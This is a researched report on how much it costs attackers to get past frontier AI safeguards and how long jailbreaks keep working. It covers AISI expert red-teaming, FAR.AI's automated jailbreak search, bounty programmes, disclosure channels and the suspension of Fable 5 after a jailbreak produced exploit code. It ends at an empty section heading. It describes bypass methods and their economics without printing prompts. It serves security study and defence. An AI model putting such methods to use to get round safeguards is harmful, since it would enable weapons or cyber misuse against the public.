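Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked what the company described as a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few customers need detailed help producing a pathogen or nerve agent, so Anthropic could block those subjects almost completely and inconvenience hardly anyone.

Defenders routinely use many of the same techniques as attackers. Anthropic sorts security requests for Fable 5 into four groups. It prohibits the most harmful requests, such as writing ransomware, and tries to allow clearly benign ones, such as debugging. Between these are a low-risk group, which it partly blocks, and a high-risk group that includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. A criminal and a penetration tester may send exactly the same request, and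 no classifier can determine from the request alone which of them has the system owner's permission.

The boundary in cybersecurity also moves. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other widely available models could find, but not those that only Fable could. A classifier that enforces this rule has to estimate how hard a vulnerability is to find, and the cutoff changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Blocking too much can weaken security just as blocking too little can, because a blocked defender may leave a flaw in place for an attacker to find with another tool.

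Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber filter is less accurate than its biology filter. In September 2026, the company charged API customers for requests that the biology filter blocked before the model answered, saying that false alarms were rarest in biology and two other categories. It didn't charge for equivalent blocks in cybersecurity.

Deciding what to permit is also difficult in biology once the filter covers more than weapons. Researchers who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. After the August update, Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. But far more people write and test software than work with dangerous viruses, so a broad cyber filter gets in the way of many more legitimate customers.

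## How much does it cost to get past the safeguards?

A skilled tester can often get past a frontier model's safeguards in less than a working day, but cheap automated attempts now fail against the best-defended models. The second premise, that some attackers have the resources to bypass safeguards, is therefore true for some attackers and doubtful for others. The resources needed also vary enormously between providers, and between requests about biology and those about other dangers.

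### AISI's expert attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's red team attacks models by arrangement with their developers. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The forbidden information extracted with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

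| System | Subject of the requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two leading systems | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Newer system, released six months later | Biology | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before its launch in 2026 | Cyberattack | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

The first two rows are the source of an often-repeated figure, a fortyfold rise in the effort needed to jailbreak a model. It compares only two systems, which AISI left unnamed. The tester used an already public weakness on the older system, while the team had to develop a new attack for the newer one. Fixing the public weakness might by itself account for some of the added hours, so the figure is poor evidence of a steady trend.

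The improvement was also largely confined to biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI team's work, Xander Davies (2025) described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others took about five hours. AISI found that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak because the safeguards didn't cover them.

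AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much money and effort each developer puts into its defences. More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. AISI and the American security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. A model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted the attacks.

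By April 2026, breaking a leading model's cyber safeguards took about as long as breaking the best biology safeguards had taken the year before. AISI's experts spent six hours finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including ones where the model acted over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The increase from the ten minutes Davies gave for harms other than biology may reflect progress, but he was describing a different model and didn't single out cyberattack.

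OpenAI then made a much larger effort of its own, using computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those particular attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

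An outsider would probably need longer than these times suggest. AISI's team had been attacking frontier models for two years when Davies spoke, and the hours in the table don't include the time spent gaining that experience. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the newer biology system. A criminal also risks losing his account while he experiments, which testers working with the developer presumably don't.

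### Anthropic's public trials

Anthropic opened its classifiers to many more attackers, of varying skill. In the bug-bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues describe, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking the prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, although a programming error led to one apparent success.

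The earlier system performed well but was too restrictive to sell. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online and invited the public to try to extract answers about chemical weapons from it, in eight stages. Over five days, participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

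The 3,700-hour total includes the time of everyone who failed, and the winner's own time was a small part of it, so it doesn't measure how long a universal jailbreak takes. The trial does show that success was rare among people who volunteered to try. AISI had also tested the classifiers with Anthropic, and Davies says his team found several attacks and helped to fix them.

Testers later spent about 1,700 hours red-teaming Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper two-stage system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Neither this result nor the bug bounty proves that no such jailbreak exists, particularly since someone who could make more than $15,000 from one had little reason to submit it for the prize.

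### FAR.AI's search for cheap jailbreaks

In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested the leading models of four companies to find out how little an attacker could spend to get past their safeguards (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Software assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks by combining known methods at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model.

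The tests used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each candidate jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it worked on fewer than half. The remaining candidates had to work on at least half of 24 new requests before FAR.AI tested them on all 72. A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over 75% of a domain's requests.

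| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. A random candidate worked as a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 about 6% of the time, while an expert's candidate worked 77% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were about 2% and 46%. An experienced attacker would expect to break either model within a few tries. The same expertise achieved nothing against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or against two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

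FAR.AI's averages of $58 and $278 may understate the cost of obtaining a single jailbreak, because they divide the total spent on the search by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker who wants only one still has to find it and then run it many times to check that it is reliable. If most of the successes are minor variations on one idea, the count also overstates the attacker's chances of finding one. Timm and colleagues allowed for this in a second estimate, which came to $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the four domains other than biology.

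FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a much lower price of $24 for getting past Grok's safeguards in the cyber domain, which appears to be an average of the first kind. The second estimate for the same domain is $206. A criminal could easily afford either sum, but both assume that he already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI warns that its figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

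The launch post also overstates what $58 bought. It describes an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and the expert's candidates also failed on Grok 4.5. So even a provider with weak safeguards in other domains had defended biology better, as we would expect from AISI's results.

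The biology result may be partly measurement error, though. Software graded the answers, and when FAR.AI's staff checked 600 of them, they found it had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every candidate's successes, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the same procedure found ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. But some of the candidates that failed in biology may still have worked.

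This problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff also read 200 answers from the same companies' earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreak that the software had missed.

### What zero successes can show

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for the two strongest models comes from a statistical argument, because an average cost can't be calculated without any successes. If each random candidate has the same small probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that *n* candidates all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long run of failures would be very unlikely if *p* were large, so the run puts an upper limit on *p*.

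The usual upper limit on *p*, the chance that a candidate works, is the value at which the chance of *n* candidates all failing is 5%. For small values of *p*, this limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures and no successes, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.3%, or about one working candidate in 333.

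Timm and colleagues convert that rate into money by multiplying four quantities:

1. the price of sending one request to the model
2. the number of requests needed to test a candidate
3. the number of candidates an attacker tries before one works
4. a correction for candidates that are near-copies of one another

When the search finds nothing, the third quantity has a zero in its denominator and becomes infinite. The researchers replace the zero with three, as if three of the candidates had worked. With 1,000 candidates, the attacker would then try about 333 before succeeding. At an invented price of $20 per test, the bound would be about $6,700. With FAR.AI's inputs, it is about $14,200.

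The $14,200 lower bound is the same for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger test that also found nothing would have produced a higher bound. The true cost could be far higher, or an attacker could search these combinations forever without success.

The bound is a lower limit on the average cost of finding a jailbreak, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If one candidate in 333 worked, for example, about one attacker in ten would by luck find a jailbreak within 35 tries, for roughly a tenth of the average cost.

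A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI tested only fixed attacks, not adaptive ones, in which the attacker changes his approach according to how the model responds. Timm and colleagues say that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed ones tend to stop making progress. They left adaptive attacks out because each needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that across the whole test would have been too expensive. The results are therefore most optimistic about how well the two best models resist attack. A determined attacker also doesn't need to test thousands of combinations on several models, so he can spend his whole budget adapting one attack to one target.

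### The newer models

Published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successors provide less information about the cost of a universal jailbreak. AISI found in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into AISI's hardest simulated company network, but the version tested lacked the public model's cyber guardrails, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test therefore did not measure the cost of getting past those guardrails.

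In biology, the research organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with different layers of defence switched on. All versions with the full safeguards refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). But with the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. If OpenAI had released the early version, the model would rarely have refused such requests from an attacker who got past the classifiers.

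OpenAI found other weaknesses in the same generation. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusals after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Safeguards can therefore get weaker from one version to the next, so a price measured on one model may not hold for its successor.

Gray Swan has measured how the newer models stand up to jailbreaks. Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker on 1 December with 17 safety tests, including one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

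| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These percentages are small, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking help with biological weapons would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weaker under sustained pressure.

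Getting past the safeguards once is much less useful to an attacker than having a universal jailbreak. It may give him only one of the dozens of answers he needs, and the failed attempts leave a record that could get his account banned. This distinction helps explain an alarming result from the technology company Cisco, whose researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. They obtained potentially dangerous answers, which is easier than finding a universal jailbreak.

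Gray Swan also runs public contests, and the results of the one in November 2026 give some idea of how common the necessary skill is. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, and about 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. The success rate ranged from 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Roughly three-quarters of the participants never succeeded.

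Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the firms it ranks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among its customers, and one of its founders sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, and it releases its results for others to examine. OpenAI's good scores would still be more convincing if a group without these ties reproduced them.

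### Expert success and cheap failure

AISI's experts have always got through, so safeguards may only slow attackers down. But FAR.AI's 1,500 candidates all failed against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the best safeguards may now work. Both can be true, since AISI got past the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI did not.

OpenAI had time to fix what AISI found before FAR.AI began, which may explain part of the difference. The teams also used different methods. AISI's experts spent hours developing attacks on a particular system, while FAR.AI tried many prepared attacks that did not change in response to the model. A safeguard can block nearly all the methods already in circulation and still have a weakness that a patient specialist will find.

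A specialist may also cost less than the search. At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200 in labour, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. That bound is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker would have to pay. An attacker needs experience most, and it is hard to buy quickly, especially for someone who can't advertise the job openly.

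A state intelligence service can employ skilled jailbreakers and give them months, so it can very probably get past the safeguards on every publicly sold model. A criminal group that already includes a good jailbreaker probably can too. In July 2026, a novice with a few hundred dollars and tools like FAR.AI's could have broken the safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though perhaps not for biology. The same novice would probably have failed against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol unless someone gave or sold him a working jailbreak.

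Davies expects the contest between attackers and developers to continue, because in his team's experience attackers have responded to each improvement in defence with more sophisticated methods. He thinks developers are a long way from stopping dedicated adversaries. OpenAI stated a more modest aim for GPT-5.6, whose safeguards focus on "making malicious use at scale harder" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-5.6*).

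A universal jailbreak costs less per request the more an attacker reuses it. If he spends $1,200 developing one, that comes to $120 per request if the provider stops him after ten requests, but only 12 cents if he gets through 10,000, before the ordinary price of using the model.

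## How long does a jailbreak keep working?

Nobody has published how long jailbreaks last on today's frontier models. Older evidence suggests that providers block well-known prompts, sometimes after months, and that attackers can often make them work again with small changes. The lifetime matters because a jailbreak that works for one afternoon may be too short-lived for an attacker who needs weeks of help.

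### The prompt, the weakness and the next weakness

If a prompt gets past a model's cyber safeguards on Monday and the provider blocks it on Thursday, that exact prompt worked for three days. The weakness behind it, perhaps a kind of request that the classifier doesn't recognise, may last much longer, because an attacker can write a new prompt that exploits it. If the provider fixes the weakness too, someone may find a different one. A model can therefore be open to some jailbreak for as long as it is on sale, even if each jailbreak is blocked within a week.

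People often use evidence about one of these lifetimes to support a claim about another. According to Davies, AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried by December 2025. This shows that a skilled team could always find a jailbreak, but not that any particular jailbreak lasts, since his team reports its attacks to developers and helps fix the weaknesses. Similarly, a prompt that was popular on social media can stop working without the company having repaired the weakness it exploited.

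Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI adapted most of their methods from public sources instead of copying the prompts. They expected providers to have patched widely circulated prompts, but thought the underlying mechanism would carry over to a new prompt. This assumption was informed by experience, but they didn't test it by comparing copied prompts with adapted ones. Their success against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that adapted public methods still worked on some frontier models in July 2026.

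### From discovery to repair

A provider can't start fixing a jailbreak it doesn't know about. If a researcher reports the jailbreak privately, few people can use it before the fix. If someone posts it publicly, the provider may find out sooner, but anyone who sees the post can use it. A criminal who finds one will probably tell nobody, so the provider has to notice the attack in its own traffic.

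According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI next reproduces the jailbreak, mitigates it and tests again. Reproducing it shows whether the method works reliably or the reporter got one lucky answer. The mitigation might be a new filter or more training for an existing classifier. A good retest includes variations on the original prompt, because otherwise it shows only that the exact prompt has stopped working. It also includes harmless requests, because a crude filter can block many of them along with the attack. OpenAI also runs automated searches for new jailbreaks after launch, so it can fix some before anyone reports them.

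A retest can be inconclusive for mundane reasons. In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration issue in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying how well the final configuration held up. The updates may well have worked. FAR.AI later failed to break GPT-5.5, but its prepared attacks may not have resembled AISI's, so we still don't know how long AISI's jailbreak kept working.

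A weakness can also return in the next model, because new training may not preserve an earlier fix. For example, the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reports that OpenAI found a drop in jailbreak resistance while preparing the models for their November 2026 launch. A separate classifier is easier to carry over, though it still has to work on the new model's outputs.

Developers leave some weaknesses unrepaired. The biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked reliably on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains its expert-guided search found about as many jailbreaks on the new model, or more. So xAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards for biology but not for the other domains.

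### Measured lifetimes

The best early measurements come from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, ChatGPT's first year. The study tested 55 of the most prominent prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, using forbidden questions on subjects from malware to legal advice.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success rate | Success rate of the best prompt |
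|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts worked almost as well on the June version as on the March version, so publicly known jailbreaks still worked after more than three months and at least one update. Most failed on the November version. The June and November versions are nearly five months apart, so the test can't show exactly when OpenAI found a defence.

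The November version also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came with one of the blocked prompts. It had apparently learned to recognise the prompts rather than the harm in the questions. OpenAI had mostly stopped the exact prompts, but the weakness remained. When the researchers altered the prompts slightly, the best success rate rose again, to as much as 85.7%, and an attacker typically needed fewer than ten tries to beat the original prompt's score.

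Shen and colleagues also report that one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. This is how long people could find the text, whether or not the prompt still worked. Twenty-eight accounts kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. An attacker who does this may have a working version long after the original has failed.

A provider's fix can weaken many jailbreaks at once. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) tested a range of attacks every two weeks and found that nearly all of them weakened on GPT-3.5 after 16 February. Results on GPT-4 were steadier over the same period, so how long a jailbreak works can depend on which of a provider's models the attacker is using.

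Later in 2024, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a provider could block a type of jailbreak after seeing one example. The researchers took one successful attack from each of six types, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on each, and trained an input classifier to block them. Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold.

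The smaller figure is the better estimate of what a real repair would achieve, because attackers will change a prompt that stops working. It's still a large improvement, and most of it came from the extra variations. After the repair, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without the variations and about 1.3% with them. The repaired classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

This experiment shows that a repair can be effective, but not how quickly a company would make one. It began with a known example, so it left out the time a provider needs to discover the attack. It also left out the time needed to approve and install the new filter. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, all much weaker than today's frontier models. The unseen variants were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could study the new filter and design an attack to defeat it.

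Peng and colleagues say that rapid response works best when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model to do serious harm. The provider may then be able to step in before the attacker finishes. If one answer is enough to do the harm, fixing the jailbreak within an hour is still too late.

For 2025 and 2026, the most useful records are about flaws other than jailbreaks. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side-channel attack, which extracts information from observable traces of a system's operation. The researchers began telling 28 AI providers about the flaw in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several still hadn't answered by November. These repairs took about two to four months, but they didn't involve jailbreak filters, so jailbreaks might take more or less time to fix.

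Ordinary software has a longer record of repair times. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI's role in software vulnerability research, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes reports of flaws to software makers. Among the fixed cases, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. The initiative gives companies 120 days, so many may have worked to the deadline.

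Jailbreak repairs should usually be faster than software patches, because a provider can change a filter on its own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a poor guide to the usual speed, because a government order had already taken the model off sale. A quick new filter may also stop only the reported prompt instead of removing the flaw itself, as a good software patch does.

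### The chance that a jailbreak is open

A simple model shows how repair speed affects the number of usable bypasses. If people discover bypasses independently at an average rate λ (lambda), and each stays usable for an average time τ (tau), then the average number open at any moment is λ × τ. For example, with one discovery a month and repairs after ten days, each bypass is open for about a third of a month, so the average is about one third.

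Under these assumptions, the number open at a given moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events. The chance that none is open is e^(−λτ), so the chance that at least one is open is:

1 − e^(−λτ)

With one discovery in each 30-day month, the results are:

| Average time usable | Average number open (λτ) | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
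| 3 days | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 10 days | 0.33 | 28% |
| 30 days | 1 | 63% |
| 100 days | 3.3 | 96% |

A provider that repaired jailbreaks as slowly as companies repair ordinary software would therefore almost always have at least one unrepaired jailbreak. Cutting the repair time from ten days to three makes a large difference, but most of that gain would disappear if people also found jailbreaks three times as often.

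These figures are for a single moment, and an attacker may be able to wait. AISI's low estimate of the open-weight lag is four months. At an average of one discovery a month, the chance of no discovery in that time is e^(−4), or about 2%. Faster repair doesn't change that chance, because it only shortens the time each bypass stays open. Somebody will almost certainly have a working jailbreak at some point during the lag, but a particular attacker may never hear of it, or may not finish his work before the provider closes it. For a novice with no contacts, λ, the rate at which he finds or hears of jailbreaks, may be close to zero.

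Real discoveries also aren't independent. A new model attracts many testers in its first days, and one successful jailbreak gives other people ideas for similar ones. Suppose jailbreaks were discovered in batches of three every three months, and the provider fixed each batch all at once after ten days. The average number open would still be one third, but the chance that at least one was open would fall from 28% to about 11%. Attackers would have a working jailbreak less often, but they would have several to choose from when they did, perhaps just after a launch. Discoveries are also linked when several providers share a weakness, because one jailbreak can then work on all their models.

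The larger difficulty is that nobody knows τ. A provider can measure the time from a report to a repair, but the jailbreak may have worked for weeks before the report. The provider's records also omit jailbreaks that nobody reports, which probably last longest.

A few secret jailbreaks can greatly raise the average time a jailbreak keeps working, even when most are repaired quickly. If a provider repaired nine out of ten jailbreaks in three days, while the tenth stayed secret and worked for 200 days, its repair records would show an average of three days, but the true average would be almost 23. With one discovery a month, the chance that at least one jailbreak works at any given time would be 53%, compared with about 10% if the provider repaired all of them in three days.

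### Bounties and reporting channels

Bounties can shorten τ because they give people a reason to report a jailbreak instead of keeping it. They also raise λ by encouraging more people to search for jailbreaks. This tradeoff is usually worthwhile, because when an honest researcher finds and reports a jailbreak, the developer can fix it before criminals use it.

A jailbreak bounty helps only if capable people can enter it. OpenAI's programme for GPT-5.5 accepted universal jailbreaks only from researchers it selected by invitation and application, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.5*. This keeps dangerous details among people OpenAI has checked, but anyone it turns away needs another place to report jailbreaks.

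In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies required confidentiality agreements for their bounties on weapons-related jailbreaks. Anthropic's terms barred participants from discussing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they were fixed. The agreements also left it unclear whether a researcher could warn a second company whose model had the same weakness, so a jailbreak might keep working there after the first company had fixed it.

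Reporting jailbreaks to xAI and Google went worse. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excluded jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because it considered them a long-term problem, and relied on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a jailbreak method. They dispute Google's reasoning, and Peng and colleagues' results partly support them, since one example of an attack was enough to block most similar attacks.

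Both men test models themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, so they have an interest in better treatment for testers. Their complaint about xAI is a single case, and the company may have fixed the problem without replying. But their criticism of the incentives is convincing, because developers grade the severity of reports about their own products and decide when to act on them. A developer may also prefer not to record a known danger, in case someone later uses the record in court.

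Publishing a jailbreak immediately would let criminals use it until the provider fixed it. The two authors therefore recommend a limited period of secrecy, as is common in software security. Anthropic's reporting channel for Fable 5's cyber safeguards comes close to this. Anyone can report a jailbreak there without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel doesn't pay for reports, so it appeals less to anyone who could sell the jailbreak instead.

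The paper also calls for an independent organisation to receive reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long each takes to fix its models. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software fixes since 1988. The tool depends on developers cooperating voluntarily. If they did, it could help produce the first public figures on how long reported jailbreaks keep working, though these would not cover jailbreaks that are kept secret.

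## What does a jailbreak give an attacker?

A jailbreak can give an attacker nearly the full ability of a frontier model, or only an answer already in a textbook. The third premise, that getting past the safeguards yields the dangerous capability, is therefore true of only some jailbreaks. It was probably false of the most famous jailbreak of 2026, which led to Claude Fable 5 going off sale for nearly three weeks.

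### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the filter would have blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, such as writing an exploit for a particular kind of flaw. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours.

Anthropic usually rates narrow jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because the attacker can do little with them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a limited jailbreak in a high-risk domain is still dangerous. Which view is right depends on the attacker. A skilled criminal who can do everything except write the exploit may need only a narrow jailbreak, while a novice needs help with nearly every step.

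These categories don't measure how useful the answers are. Safeguards block requests largely by subject, and a lot of material on dangerous subjects is public. Anthropic later gave the lowest possible rating to one example, a well-known database attack taken from common tutorials, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

An attacker may also be able to get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell these attacks, so a jailbroken model adds something only if its attack is better than the ones for sale. When one model refuses a request, the attacker can also take it to another, as FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), points out.

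A model can help a novice even if it provides only public information. If he would need a month to find and understand a set of scattered papers, a model that explains them in an afternoon saves him most of that time, even though an expert would gain nothing. Mitchell reports that Anthropic's scoring counts large savings in time, expertise or resources as a gain.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told senior US officials that the model's safeguards could fail, according to Politico's reporting in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with the discussions said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

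Amazon's researchers found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials had misunderstood the problem and that the jailbreak was narrow. The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites officials who described nearly 24 hours of persuasion, and a source familiar with Anthropic's position who said the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model.

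At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company's own foreign employees.

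Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that queried Fable every minute to see when it would stop. His access ended at 9:59 that evening, more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*).

Export controls were an awkward tool for this. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that governments designed them for goods, software and technical information that cross borders, whereas the weights of models like Fable stay in the United States while people abroad use them. By requiring a licence for foreign users, the government treated access to the model as an export and, in effect, decided that its capabilities could leave the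 country even if the weights stayed.

The government eased the order on 26 June, allowing a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after the Commerce Department reviewed the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

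### The government's account

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions. Most of what we know about the government's thinking comes from anonymous officials, who complained about much more than the jailbreak.

A dispute over who could use Mythos greatly reduced the White House's already low trust in Anthropic, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report republished by The Spokesman-Review. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had it, and officials said the company took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic revoked its access. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name, and said officials threatened export controls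 only after Amazon's warning.

According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable before the government had set up a clearinghouse that could have approved it, although that approval was supposed to be voluntary. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns about Fable, too.

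The most serious claim was Semafor's report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. Financial Express notes that the report didn't make clear what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that officials had never raised it with the company and that it blocks access from inside China.

A government that doesn't know who has a powerful model has some reason to act on even a small failure, because it can't tell what else has gone wrong. That reason concerns Anthropic's reliability and isn't evidence that Amazon's jailbreak gave anyone a dangerous new ability.

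### What Amazon's jailbreak added

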